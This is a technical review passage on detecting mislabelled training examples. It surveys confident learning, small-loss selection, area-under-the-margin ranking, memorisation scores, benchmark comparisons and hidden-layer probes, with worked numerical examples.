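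Filtering still improved accuracy. At the 20% noise level, a decision tree's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 83.5% with the majority filter and to 82.8% with the consensus filter, compared with 85.6% with no added noise. The majority filter achieved this even though it discarded a fifth of the correct labels. Brodley and Friedl concluded that keeping wrong labels does more harm than losing right ones, at least when data are plentiful. When the three classifiers voted on new inputs, the vote was 80.1% accurate after training on unfiltered data and 84.6% after majority filtering, so voting did not replace filtering.

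### Confident learning

A plain filter treats every class alike, although a model may be routinely more confident about some classes than others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, corrected for this with a separate threshold for each class. Their method has five steps:

1. Use cross-validation to get predicted probabilities for each example from a model that did not train on it.
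2. For each class $j$, average the predicted probability of $j$ over the $n_j$ examples with that given label. This is the class threshold, $t_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,\tilde y_i=j}\hat p_j(x_i)$.
3. For each example, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. The most probable of these is the example's likely label. If no class qualifies, leave the example out of the count.
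4. Count the examples with each combination of given and likely label, then scale each row of the table to the number of examples with that given label.
5. Flag examples whose given and likely labels differ, and rank them by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other.

Here is the calculation for eight images.

| Image | Given label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Likely label |
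|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | Cat |
| 2 | Cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | Cat |
| 3 | Cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | Cat |
| 4 | Cat | 0.20 | 0.80 | Dog |
| 5 | Dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | Dog |
| 6 | Dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | Dog |
| 7 | Dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
| 8 | Dog | 0.85 | 0.15 | Cat |

The threshold for cats is the average of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.20, which is 0.65. The threshold for dogs is 0.55. Counting the likely labels gives this table:

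| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 |

Confident learning flags images 4 and 8. It ranks image 8 first because its difference is −0.70, compared with −0.60 for image 4. A plain filter would also have flagged image 7, since "cat" is its most probable class, but confident learning does not because 0.55 is low for a cat in this dataset. Scaling the second row from three images to four gives 1.33 estimated errors among the dogs. The estimated noise rate is therefore $2.33/8$, or 29%.

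Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds every error exactly if the noise depends only on the class and the predicted probabilities are accurate enough to fall on the right side of each threshold. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise and a ResNet-50. At 20% noise, precision was 67% to 70% and recall 86% to 88%, depending on how concentrated the errors were. At 40% noise, precision rose to 77% or 78% and recall was 84% to 91%. They also ran the method on ImageNet's original training labels, checked a random sample of 500 flagged images, and found a problem with 58%. These problems included overlapping classes and pictures of several objects as well as plain errors.

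The thresholds do not always suit the data. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), confident learning caught only 42.3% of the mislabelled images in PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. It often ranked examples about as well as ALED, the paper's own Bayesian method, so much of the shortfall came from its thresholds. ALED's advantage shrank when the researchers trained networks from scratch instead of using pretrained ones. Every method did poorly on BreastMNIST, which has only 546 training examples.

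### Small losses early in training

Cross-validation requires training several models. It takes less compute to train one model and use its loss on each example early in training, before it has fitted many individual wrong labels. When Baygorrea and Gomes ranked MNIST labels at 80% noise, the loss over the first 10 passes worked far better than the loss over the first 50.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, built this selection into training. Two networks see the same small batch of examples, and each picks those on which its own loss is smallest. Each network then trains on the other's selection. A single network that trained on its own choices would tend to reinforce its mistakes, whereas two networks with different starting weights make partly different ones. After pass $T$, the share of each batch that a network keeps is

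$$R(T)=1-\tau\min\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\,1\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the noise rate and $T_k$ is 10 passes. At 50% noise, the networks keep 95% of each batch in the first pass and half from the tenth pass onwards. The method therefore needs the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assumed they knew. On MNIST with 45% of labels moved to one particular wrong class, Co-teaching reached a test accuracy of 87.6%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training.

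The losses themselves can supply an estimate of the noise rate. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, treated them as a mixture of two overlapping groups, one for correct labels and one for wrong labels. If $\lambda$ is the estimated share of wrong labels and $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the fitted distributions of losses in the two groups, a label with loss $\ell$ is wrong with probability

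$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\ell)=\frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{wrong}}(\ell)}{\lambda\,p_{\text{wrong}}(\ell)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{right}}(\ell)}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.2 and a particular loss is ten times as common among wrong labels as among right ones, the probability that a label with that loss is wrong is $2/(2+0.8)=71\%$.

Many mixture models use Gaussian distributions, which are symmetric, but the losses of correctly labelled examples cluster near zero. Arazo and colleagues therefore used beta distributions, which can be skewed. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, this improved the area under the ROC curve by about 0.05. They refitted the mixture after every pass through the data. The more suspect a label was, the more weight they gave the network's prediction relative to that label. The approach works only if the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples differ enough to separate them, so it fails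 if the first fit comes after the network has memorised the wrong labels.

### Forgetting events and the area under the margin

A single pass is also noisy evidence, because predictions fluctuate. A forgetting event occurs when a model's prediction matches an example's given label after one pass but not after the next. We expect more of these events for mislabelled examples, because updates from similar, correctly labelled examples keep pushing the prediction away from the wrong label. *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Self-Filtering that uses such changes to distinguish mislabelled examples from those near the boundary between classes.

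Counting only forgetting events, where a prediction stops matching its label, can miss the most suspicious labels. Over five passes, an example whose prediction matches its label only on the second and fourth has two forgetting events, while an example that never matches has none. Counting mismatches instead gives 3 for the first example and 5 for the second, which more sensibly ranks the second as more suspicious.

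Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, recorded how large the disagreement was as well as whether there was one. Their score is the average margin over $T$ passes:

$$\mathrm{AUM}_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z^{(t)}_{\tilde y_i}(x_i)-\max_{k\ne\tilde y_i}z^{(t)}_k(x_i)\Big),$$

where $z^{(t)}_k(x_i)$ is the model's score for class $k$ at pass $t$. A mislabelled picture might have margins of −2, −1 and 3, which average 0. A correctly labelled one might have margins of 1, 3 and 5, which average 3. Both end with a positive margin, so the final predictions match both given labels, but the average still reflects the early disagreement. To limit memorisation, Pleiss and colleagues stopped recording before the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, about halfway through a normal run.

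The best cut-off for the average margin varies between datasets. With 40% noise, most CIFAR-10 images with a negative average margin were mislabelled, but on CIFAR-100 up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had a negative average. To set the cut-off without trusted labels, Pleiss and colleagues relabelled a random sample of examples as an extra, fake class. With 45,000 images in ten classes, the fake class gets $45{,}000/11\approx4{,}091$ examples. All of its labels are wrong by construction, so the network can fit them only by memorising. The method flags any other example whose average margin is no higher than the 99th percentile of the fake class. A second run with a different sample covers the examples that were in the fake class the first time.

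Precision and recall were consistently at least 90% at high rates of symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Mislabelled examples were harder to find when noise was low and the dataset had more classes. The ranking hardly depended on the network. Rankings from ResNets and DenseNets (another image-recognition design) of various depths had a correlation above 98%, compared with about 75% for rankings by training loss and about 40% for rankings by the loss on examples left out in cross-validation.

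Asymmetric noise can make the fake-class cut-off fail. Suppose 40% of bird pictures have wrong labels and a network has learned only how often each label occurs. A margin is then the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities.

| Label on a bird picture | Probability of that label | Typical margin |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, errors spread over nine classes | 4.4%, against 60% for "bird" | −2.6 |
| Fake class | 9.1%, against 54.5% for "bird" | −1.8 |
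| Wrong, always "dog" | 40%, against 60% for "bird" | −0.4 |

The method flags the evenly spread errors because they fall below the fake class, but it misses birds labelled "dog", which do not. Recall was high at 20% asymmetric noise but fell at 30% and 40%. Removing the flagged images from CIFAR-10 at 40% noise reduced test error from 43.3% to 12.5% for symmetric noise, but only from 43.7% to 41.3% for asymmetric noise.

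### Leave-one-out scores and influence

Feldman's memorisation score compares how often a model predicts an example's given label when it trains with that example and when it trains without it. Computing the score exactly for 50,000 examples would take 50,001 training sets, and several runs on each to average out chance. Feldman and Zhang reduced the cost by training many models on random subsets and reusing each model for every example. With 1,000 models that each train on a random 70% of the data, about 700 have seen any given example and 300 have not. The standard error of its score is then at most

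$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{700}+\frac{0.25}{300}}\approx0.035.$$

That is accurate enough to find strongly memorised labels, but it still requires 1,000 training runs, compared with four for a typical cross-validation.

The extra cost buys little if the model interpolates. It then always predicts the given label after training with the example, so the first probability is 1 and

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=1-P[\hat y_i=\tilde y_i\mid\text{trained without } i].$$

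When a model interpolates its training data, an example's memorisation score depends only on predictions from models that did not see the example. Cross-validated filters use the same kind of predictions, but leave-one-out models have the advantage of training on nearly all the data. If a model does not interpolate, a wrong label that it never fits gets a low score, so the score measures memorisation rather than label quality.

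Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating what would happen if an example had slightly less weight. For an example's effect on its own loss, the estimate is

$$\text{self-influence}(i)=g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the example's loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. For a network with a million parameters, $H$ has $10^{12}$ entries, so in practice researchers have to approximate it. The estimate also inherits the problem with training loss. Near interpolation, the gradients shrink on right and wrong labels alike, and $H$ can become so close to singular that its inverse is unstable.

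Precision can be low even if the memorisation score is exact. In the earlier example, 18 of the 100 singletons (examples that are the only members of their subpopulations) had wrong labels. A model that memorises all 100 gives them all high scores, so flagging them would have a precision of 18%. Recall falls when similar images share a wrong label, because a model can learn that label from the other images, which lowers their scores. Feldman and Zhang do not report a precision or recall comparable with those of the other detectors.

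### How the detectors compare

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tested scores from ordinary training runs and from cross-validation on twelve datasets. Each method had to flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, so precision and recall are equal, and the table shows their shared value. In "pair noise", the mislabelled examples from a class all get the label of one other class. The last three columns show results for labels with natural errors. The CIFAR-10N labels here are the majority votes of three crowd workers, and Food-101N contains food photographs from the web.

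| Score | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 20% pair | CIFAR-100, 20% pair | CIFAR-10N, 9% | Clothing1M, 38% | Food-101N, 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the last pass | 91% | 87% | 51% | 66% | 68% | 56% |
| Share of passes with a mismatch | 92% | 94% | 82% | 76% | 70% | 67% |
| Average margin (AUM) | 93% | 92% | 78% | 76% | 71% | 62% |
| Average margin, cross-validated | 92% | 81% | 65% | 74% | 71% | 61% |
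| Margin of average probabilities | 93% | 94% | 82% | 77% | 72% | 65% |
| Confident learning, cross-validated | 76% | 77% | 55% | 48% | 58% | 34% |

Pickler and colleagues recommend a new combination, the margin of average probabilities, which averages the predicted probabilities over all passes before computing the margin. It was close to the best in most settings. The kind of noise matters more than the ranking of methods. Every score in the table found at least three quarters of the symmetric errors on CIFAR-10, but none found more than 77% of the natural errors in the last three columns.

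The table is somewhat unfair to confident learning, which determines its own number of flags. When it flagged too few examples, randomly chosen ones filled the rest of its quota. Pickler and colleagues also compared the two methods using the number of flags that confident learning produced. With 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, confident learning missed 24% of the errors and the margin of average probabilities missed 14%. On CIFAR-10N, confident learning missed 55% and the margin missed 45%.

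Cross-validation usually made the average margin worse at finding errors. Each model trains on less data, and the models may differ in confidence, which makes their scores hard to combine into one ranking. Cross-validation helped more when the final model had memorised many errors. On a dataset of human movements with 20% symmetric noise, the final margin found 68% of the errors with an ordinary run and 74% with cross-validation. Averaging each example's loss over an ordinary run found 95%.

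Training length made a large difference on the same dataset. Using the loss at the last pass, Pickler and colleagues found 67% of the errors. They then used rechecked labels for 10% of the training set to choose a better pass, and found 96% using the loss at that pass. Few users have so many rechecked labels, and the gains for averaged scores were usually small, so it may be better to recheck flagged examples instead.

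A more elaborate method, CTRL, groups examples by the shape of their loss curves. One version gave the best result on three of the seven tabular datasets. Another version missed 53% of the errors on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, while the average margin missed 9%.

There is less evidence about model size. Pickler and colleagues did not compare networks of different sizes on the same dataset. Pleiss and colleagues found a high correlation between rankings in their experiments, which suggests that an averaged margin depends little on depth. If a larger network fits wrong labels sooner, a single loss should be informative for a shorter period, which is another reason to average over passes.

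In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), several methods for finding errors in object-detection datasets proposed similar numbers of possible errors but ranked the real ones very differently. A reviewer with time to check only the top few hundred proposals would therefore find many more errors with some methods than with others.

All these scores fail when a model learns to expect the wrong label. In the part of Clothing1M with known errors, one class had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most detectors did no better than chance on that class. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found a similar problem in a benchmark of 400,000 documents. Nobody had specified the boundaries of some categories, so the same errors recur in the training, validation and test sets. Models learn the mistaken convention and give the wrong labels high confidence, which undermines confident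 learning, loss rankings and the area under the margin. The audit therefore relied on people to estimate the error rate. Even on CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a poor match between the errors confident learning flagged and those people recognised.

### Rare examples that look like errors

A filter can also flag a correct label because the example is unusual. Brodley and Friedl's fire data is an extreme case. Before they added any noise, the training set had about 2,481 days without fires and 972 days with fires, which were divided into seven levels of severity. The majority filter kept 84% of the days without fires but only 5% of the days with them, and it removed almost all of the most severe fires.

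Accuracy on new data still rose, because a classifier that predicts "no fire" every day is right about 70% of the time. Better average accuracy after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that a detector removed only errors. Comparing the share of each class before and after filtering would have revealed the problem.

Testing a detector on nearly clean data is useful for the same reason. Pleiss and colleagues ran three methods on the original CIFAR labels, including INCV, a repeated cross-validation filter, and the loss mixture method of Arazo and colleagues, which reduces the weight of suspect labels instead of removing the examples.

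| Method | CIFAR-10: flagged | CIFAR-10: test error | CIFAR-100: flagged | CIFAR-100: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 8.1% | – | 33.0% |
| Loss mixture | 15.5% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 34.9% |
| INCV | 8.5% | 9.1% | 27.4% | 38.2% |
| Area under the margin | 3.0% | 7.9% | 13.0% | 31.8% |

Reviewers have found errors in about 0.5% of CIFAR-10's test labels and 6% of CIFAR-100's. Those are lower bounds, and the error rates in the training labels may differ, but all three methods probably flagged many correct labels. Removing 13% of CIFAR-100 still improved predictions slightly, perhaps because some of the removed images were too ambiguous to be useful.

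A consensus filter removes an example only if all its classifiers misclassify it, so it keeps an unusual example if even one of them can learn the exception, but it also keeps more errors. The average margin can also help protect hard but correct examples, since they often gain a positive margin earlier than mislabelled ones. Neither method can help with a true singleton, because nothing else in the data supports its label. According to Feldman's long-tail argument, fitting the label can improve generalization in this case.

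ChronoSelect adds a boundary category between clean and mislabelled examples. It keeps four running averages, from long-term to recent, of the predictions for weakly and strongly altered versions of each image. An example counts as clean if its loss falls steadily from the oldest average to the newest and the predictions for the two versions agree. If the loss falls steadily but the predictions sometimes disagree, the example counts as a boundary case, and training uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. If the loss does not fall steadily, Wang and colleagues ignore the label and train two networks to agree about the image, so a rare example in this group loses its label but its image is still used. The boundary category is therefore most useful for examples that the network is already learning, and a singleton that it has not begun to fit may still be grouped with the mislabelled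 examples.

A person can review the flagged examples before any are discarded. At 50% precision, the reviewer has to check two labels for each error found, and the correctly labelled example stays in the dataset. But reviewers need enough expertise to recognise which flagged labels are correct. Someone who cannot tell a sidewinder from a horned viper may change a label that was right.

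## Signals from inside the network

Once a network has fitted every training label, its predictions on the training set no longer distinguish wrong labels from right ones. Researchers therefore look for signs of wrong labels in the boundaries between predicted classes, in the shape of the loss around each example, and in the hidden layers, which compute the features that the output layer uses. Nearly all of this evidence comes from labels corrupted at random, so little is known about how well these signals work on natural errors.

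### The critical sample ratio

A network that isolates a wrong label has to draw extra boundaries around it. To estimate how densely boundaries fill the space of inputs, Arpit and colleagues call an example $x$ critical if a nearby point $\hat x$ has a different predicted class:

$$\arg\max_i f_i(x)\neq\arg\max_j f_j(\hat x)\quad\text{for some }\hat x\text{ with }\|x-\hat x\|_\infty\le r.$$

Here $f_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, and the condition on the right means that no pixel changes by more than $r$. The critical sample ratio is the share of a dataset's examples that are critical. Arpit and colleagues set $r$ to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change far too small for a person to see. Other values led to the same conclusions.

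For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with one boundary between two classes. With $r=0.001$, about 0.2% of the inputs are critical. If the model fits ten wrong labels by giving each its own small region, it adds 20 boundaries, and the ratio rises to about 4.2%.

Images have too many pixels for an exhaustive check. The search starts at the image and repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction given by the gradient of the network's output, while staying within the box. Random noise in each step stops the search from getting stuck where the gradient is zero. The search can still miss a point, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

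On CIFAR-10, the ratio rose gradually during training and then levelled off, even with the real labels. It was much higher with random labels. With partly random labels, noisier data gave higher ratios, and the ratio climbed steeply as the networks moved from fitting the general pattern to fitting the noise.

Computing the ratio requires no labels, because it compares the network's predictions only with each other. Arpit and colleagues set the noise rate themselves, so their experiment shows that noise raises the ratio, but not that the extra boundaries cause the drop in accuracy, since fitting noise could cause both. Replacing images with random pixels also raised the ratio, so a high value is not specific to wrong labels. Arpit and colleagues used validation images because the ratio first rises and then falls on training images. Training keeps pushing those images away from the boundaries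 after the network has fitted them.

### Sharpness around a training example

Sharpness measures record how quickly the loss changes near a training example. Gamba and colleagues average the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input,

$$J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\frac{\partial L(x_i,\tilde y_i)}{\partial x_i}\right\|_2,$$

where $L$ is the loss on the given label. They also measure curvature, which is how quickly the gradient itself changes, by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradients at slightly recoloured copies.

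Like the training loss, the gradient of the loss at a training point can be small simply because the network is confident in the given label. In a two-class network that assigns probability $p$ to that label, the gradient of the loss equals $-(1-p)$ times the gradient of the margin. At 99.9% confidence, that factor is only 0.001, so the loss can look flat even where the margin changes quickly. Gamba and colleagues also averaged sharpness over a wider region, following paths of increasingly strong alterations to each image.

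Sharpness followed double descent over both training time and width, and it peaked higher around mislabelled images than around correctly labelled ones. Wide networks also fit wrong labels smoothly, so a flat loss around an example is not evidence that its label is right. The sharpness measures use only the given labels, but comparing sharpness around right and wrong labels requires knowing which are which. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error, but Gamba and colleagues also produced smooth networks that did not predict better, so smoothness alone is not enough for good predictions.

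*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) scored each training example by the curvature of the loss around it. Wrong labels were added to a training set of 60,000 images, and a network was trained to 100% training accuracy. Most images had very low curvature, while the mislabelled images had some of the highest values. A rare but correctly labelled image that the network has to memorise could also score highly.

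Curvature may not identify individual memorised examples in other types of model. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images, and found that average curvature indicated how much the whole model had memorised. However, the curvature of a single training image was a poor guide to how often the model copied it. The experiment involved no label noise, so it does not contradict the results for classifiers.

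### Neighbours in the last hidden layer

Gu and colleagues tested whether most of a mislabelled image's nearest correctly labelled neighbours in the last hidden layer belong to its true class. The results depended strongly on the network.

| Network and data | Near the interpolation threshold | Widest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, 4,000 MNIST images | About 70% pass | Nearly 100% |
| Five-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Fewer than 60% | About 60% |
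| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |

In the hidden layer of the ResNet18s, mislabelled images were grouped with the class of their wrong label, so a dog labelled "cat" was placed near cats. Test error in these networks still fell beyond the threshold. Keeping mislabelled images near their true class is therefore not necessary for the second descent, although the two occurred together in the other designs. With added label noise, the wide convolutional networks were about 5 points more accurate than the wide ResNet18s, which fits the idea that separating mislabelled images from the class of their wrong label helps. But the two designs differ in many other ways, and the study did not test whether moving images within the hidden layer changes accuracy.

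A high pass rate also has to be compared with the rate in an untrained network. Some mislabelled digits would pass even there, because pictures of the same digit resemble each other before any training. The test requires the true labels, so it can be used only in experiments or on rechecked data.

### How much noise changes the hidden layers

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared whole hidden layers without using any labels. Their measure, information imbalance, records whether images that are close together in one representation, $A$, are also close in another, $B$. For each of $N$ images, it finds the nearest neighbour in $A$ and then that neighbour's rank by distance in $B$, counting from zero:

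$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac2N\,\big\langle\text{rank in }B\text{ of the nearest neighbour in }A\big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote an average over images. An imbalance of 0 means nearest neighbours in $A$ are still nearest neighbours in $B$, and an imbalance of 1 means the two arrangements are unrelated. With 2,000 images and an average rank of 100, the imbalance is 0.1. The imbalance from $A$ to $B$ can differ from the imbalance from $B$ to $A$, and the representation that better predicts the other is more informative.

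One study trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. For each width and noise level, it used 2,000 test images to compare ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The imbalance between their last hidden layers peaked near the interpolation threshold, much like test error. In very wide networks, it fell towards zero at every noise level, and the hidden layers of networks trained with and without added noise became nearly equivalent.

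The class scores, which follow the last hidden layer, behaved differently. The imbalance between the scores of two wide networks approached zero only without added noise. With noise, it settled at a level that depended on the noise rate, even though both networks had trained on the same wrong labels. Moderate noise therefore mainly affected the final step from hidden layer to scores in these networks.

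This does not conflict with the ResNet18 result. Umar and colleagues did not test ResNets, and they compared test images, whereas Gu and colleagues looked at the mislabelled training images. A network could move the mislabelled images a long way without rearranging the test images much.

In networks with about 20 or 30 parameters per training example, hidden-layer features learned from entirely random labels were less informative than those of a network with random weights. A classifier trained on correct labels was also more accurate with the random-weight features than with the features learned from random labels.

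Umar and colleagues suggest using the imbalance between class scores to estimate how noisy a dataset is. The method requires several networks trained from different starting weights, but no true labels or test set. It would probably miss errors that follow a pattern, because networks that learn the same mistaken pattern should arrange the images in similar ways. Umar and colleagues also found that networks with a lower imbalance between the hidden layer and the class scores had a lower loss. Network size was fixed in that comparison, so differences in noise rate may explain both the lower imbalance and the lower loss.

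### Recovering true labels from an inner layer

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether inner layers still hold the true class after the output has memorised the wrong one. They trained networks until training accuracy reached at least 99%, or for 500 passes, and then attached a probe, a simple classifier that reads a single layer:

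1. For each class, collect the layer's outputs for all training images with that given label.
2. Find the main directions in which those outputs vary, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance.
3. Assign a new image to the class whose set of directions makes the smallest angle with the image's own output.

The probe uses the same noisy labels as the network and needs true labels only for scoring. For the best layer, the table shows the probe's relative gain in test accuracy over the network.

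| Network and data | 18% wrong labels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | +10.9% | +31.6% | +75.0% | +159.9% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | +7.5% | +33.5% | +84.9% | +189.0% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | +2.3% | +6.3% | +27.0% | +60.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.4% | +20.3% | +67.3% | +119.2% |

With 72% of the MNIST labels wrong, for example, the network classified 34% of test images correctly and the probe more than 80%. Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by its test accuracy, so these gains are somewhat inflated.

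The probe also recovered true labels on the training images. With 36% of the MNIST labels wrong, the probe at one inner layer gave the true digit for over 90% of the training set. Even if it got every correctly labelled image right, it must have recovered the true digit for at least 72% of the mislabelled ones.

Part of this success does not depend on training the network. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026), the same probe scored well above chance on networks with random weights. At low noise, the probe did better on trained networks than on untrained ones. But with 72% of the MNIST labels wrong, it did better on the untrained fully connected network. The most striking MNIST result is therefore poor evidence that training had preserved information about the digits.

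The probe is also unreliable for correcting labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy used its predictions to relabel a 200-class image dataset in which about 20% of the labels were wrong. The relabelling corrected 5.9% of the wrong labels but replaced 24.5% of the right ones with wrong ones, which raised the noise rate to about 38%. The probe was still more accurate than the network on test images, so a probe's test accuracy is not enough to justify using it to relabel the training set.

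### Editing the output layer

The 2026 experiments also tracked the probe's accuracy during training. In most networks, it rose with the network's accuracy until early learning ended. The network's accuracy then dropped sharply, while the probe's usually dropped less and levelled off higher. The accuracy of an ordinary logistic regression probe often declined with the network's in at least one or two layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that this happens because the logistic regression probe is trained to match the given labels, so it can fit the wrong ones too.

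They then built a linear probe that uses only one direction per class, which let them test the output layer directly. They replaced the output layer's weights with these directions, set its constant terms to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. In most cases, test accuracy improved without further training. In several of the edited networks, agreement with the given training labels fell to roughly the share of labels that were correct, as it would if the network had stopped reproducing the wrong ones.

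This is stronger evidence about cause than the other hidden-layer tests provide, because only the output weights changed. The last hidden layer in those networks still held information that the original output weights kept the network from using. Similarly, the second-to-last layer of the addition model studied by Du and colleagues often still gave the true digit.

ResNet-18 was again the exception. Its most useful information was in early layers, which this edit cannot change, and the edit often made its predictions worse, especially at low noise. When Ketha and Ramaswamy edited networks after 40 passes through the training data and then trained them on the noisy labels for another 60, accuracy often declined again, although these results come from single runs.

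### Random-label heads

Random-label heads measure how much a network's features reveal about individual training images, without changing the labels for the main task. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, the head is a single extra layer that learns to predict a fixed random label for each image. When the head is used only for measurement, the rest of the network doesn't learn from the random labels, so it trains exactly as it would without the head.

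The head can predict an image's random label only if the features distinguish that image from others. The ImageNet experiments used 100,000 random labels, or about 13 images per label, so guessing would be right 0.001% of the time. By the end of training on the ordinary ImageNet labels, a head on the last layer of a vision transformer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. Its accuracy began to rise shortly before training and test accuracy separated, around the twentieth pass through the training data.

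A slow-learning head could produce the same rise. To rule this out, the researchers froze the main network at different points in training and trained a new head each time. The new heads also did poorly on early versions of the network, and they could not fit the labels at all when the network still had its random starting weights. The rise therefore reflected changes in the network's features.

Accuracy varied with depth, width and architecture. In the vision transformer, it was close to zero after the first block and increased towards the output. The first block's output must still contain much information about each image, but a single layer can't use it to tell images apart. In RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to sort questions by topic, accuracy peaked at the seventh of 12 layers and then fell. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with width until it reached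 100%. Across those widths, it also correlated strongly with how well the whole network could fit random labels when trained only on them.

The paper interprets head accuracy as an estimate of Rademacher complexity, a theoretical measure of how well a set of models $\mathcal H$ can match random labels. For $m$ examples with random labels $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, it is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big].$$

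The formula for Rademacher complexity takes the best match over every model in the set, while training a head searches only over ways to read the features of one trained network. Head accuracy is therefore useful for comparing networks, but the theoretical guarantees of Rademacher complexity do not apply to it.

The size of the head also affects the result. With only ten random labels, a head with a large added hidden layer recovered far more of them from the same kind of network. A small head did worse on larger datasets. Comparisons between networks are therefore meaningful only with the same head design and a similar number of images. A head on one layer can miss memorisation in other layers. When the regulariser built on these heads suppressed the signal at the last layer, accuracy rose at layers 2 to 6.

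Heads can be used without true labels, but the researchers checked them using artificial label errors. In the ImageNet runs with 10% label noise, the dropout, weight decay and label smoothing settings that lowered head accuracy also lowered the share of wrong labels that the network fitted. The two can change together because both depend on how well the network can tell individual images apart. However, head accuracy does not show which labels are wrong, and a network may not need to tell individual images apart to learn a mistake that annotators make consistently.
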